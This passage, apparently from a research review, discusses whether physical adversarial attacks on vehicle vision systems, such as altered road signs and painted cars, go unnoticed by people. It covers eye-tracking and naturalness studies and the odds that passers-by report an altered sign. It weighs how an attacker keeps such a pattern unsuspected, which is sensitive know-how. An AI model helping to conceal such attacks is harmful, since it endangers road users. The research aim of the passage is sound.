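None of the viewer tests measured whether a change goes unnoticed in ordinary life. Zhao and colleagues told people to look for perturbations, and Fazlija and colleagues asked them to judge whether each picture was modified. People driving or walking past would presumably notice less. To test this, researchers would have to give viewers another task, such as deciding when to brake, and only afterwards ask whether anything had looked odd.

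Designing a pattern to escape attention may also be difficult. DAS, one of the attacks in PAN, was meant to do this, but eye tracking showed no distinctive difference between how people looked at it and at the other attacks. Across the whole study, people rated attacks as less natural when their gaze stayed more on the vehicle.

For a roadside attacker, avoiding suspicion usually matters most, because the attack has to stay in place until the right car passes. It can be in full view if everyone takes it for dirt, graffiti or an advertisement. Among these studies, the naturalness ratings in PAN are the closest measure of this, but an indirect one, because someone can find a painted car odd without suspecting an attack or telling anyone.

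The more people see an altered sign, the less suspicious it must look for the attack to go unreported. If each passer-by independently has a one in a hundred chance of reporting the sign, the chance that none of 200 people reports it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. An attack that needs only a few minutes on a quiet road could succeed with a pattern that someone would soon report in a city centre. Even then, a driver who is paying attention may read the sign correctly and brake, whether or not the sticker looks suspicious.
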